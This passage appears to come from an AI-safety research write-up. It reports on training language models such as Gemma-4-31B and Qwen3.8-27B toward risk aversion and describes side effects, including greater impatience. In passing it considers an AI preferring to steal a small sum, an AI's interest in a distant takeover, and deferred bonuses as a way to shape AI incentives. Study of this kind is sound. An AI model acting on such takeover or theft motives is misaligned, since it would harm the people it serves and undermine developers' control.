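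Gemma-4-31B, which had the best score in the table, put nothing into the gamble every time it had to divide a budget, typically in a two-token answer. It also turned down all 64 bets in a set that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 should accept. With the description in its instructions, the same model accepted all 64. Training seems to have taught it to avoid gambles in general, which is worrying because an AI like that might prefer stealing a small sum to earning a less certain wage.

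The caution also spread unevenly across types of gambles. Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice in 81% of gambles with computing time, up from 23%, but its choices about saving lives didn't change. The lack of change may be a success, because the description tells the model to be cautious only with its own resources. But Gemma-4-12B also became more cautious with a user's money, making the CARA choice in 57% of those gambles, up from 23%.

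Descriptions that stated an identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than descriptions that gave procedures beginning with "whenever". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for smaller rewards sooner. Averaged over the 12 descriptions, the share of answers showing this preference rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. Part of the rise in the Qwen model may come from the training method, since a description of a friendly museum keeper that didn't mention risk raised the share to 53%. The same description left Gemma-4-31B at 6%, so the cautious character is the more likely cause of that model's rise.

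Impatience could make an AI less interested in a distant takeover, but it would also make deferred bonuses more expensive. If the AI discounted future money at 50% a year instead of 10%, a bonus paid in five years would have to be about $3,000 instead of $633. That is still cheap, but developers would have to defer payment most often for alignment research.
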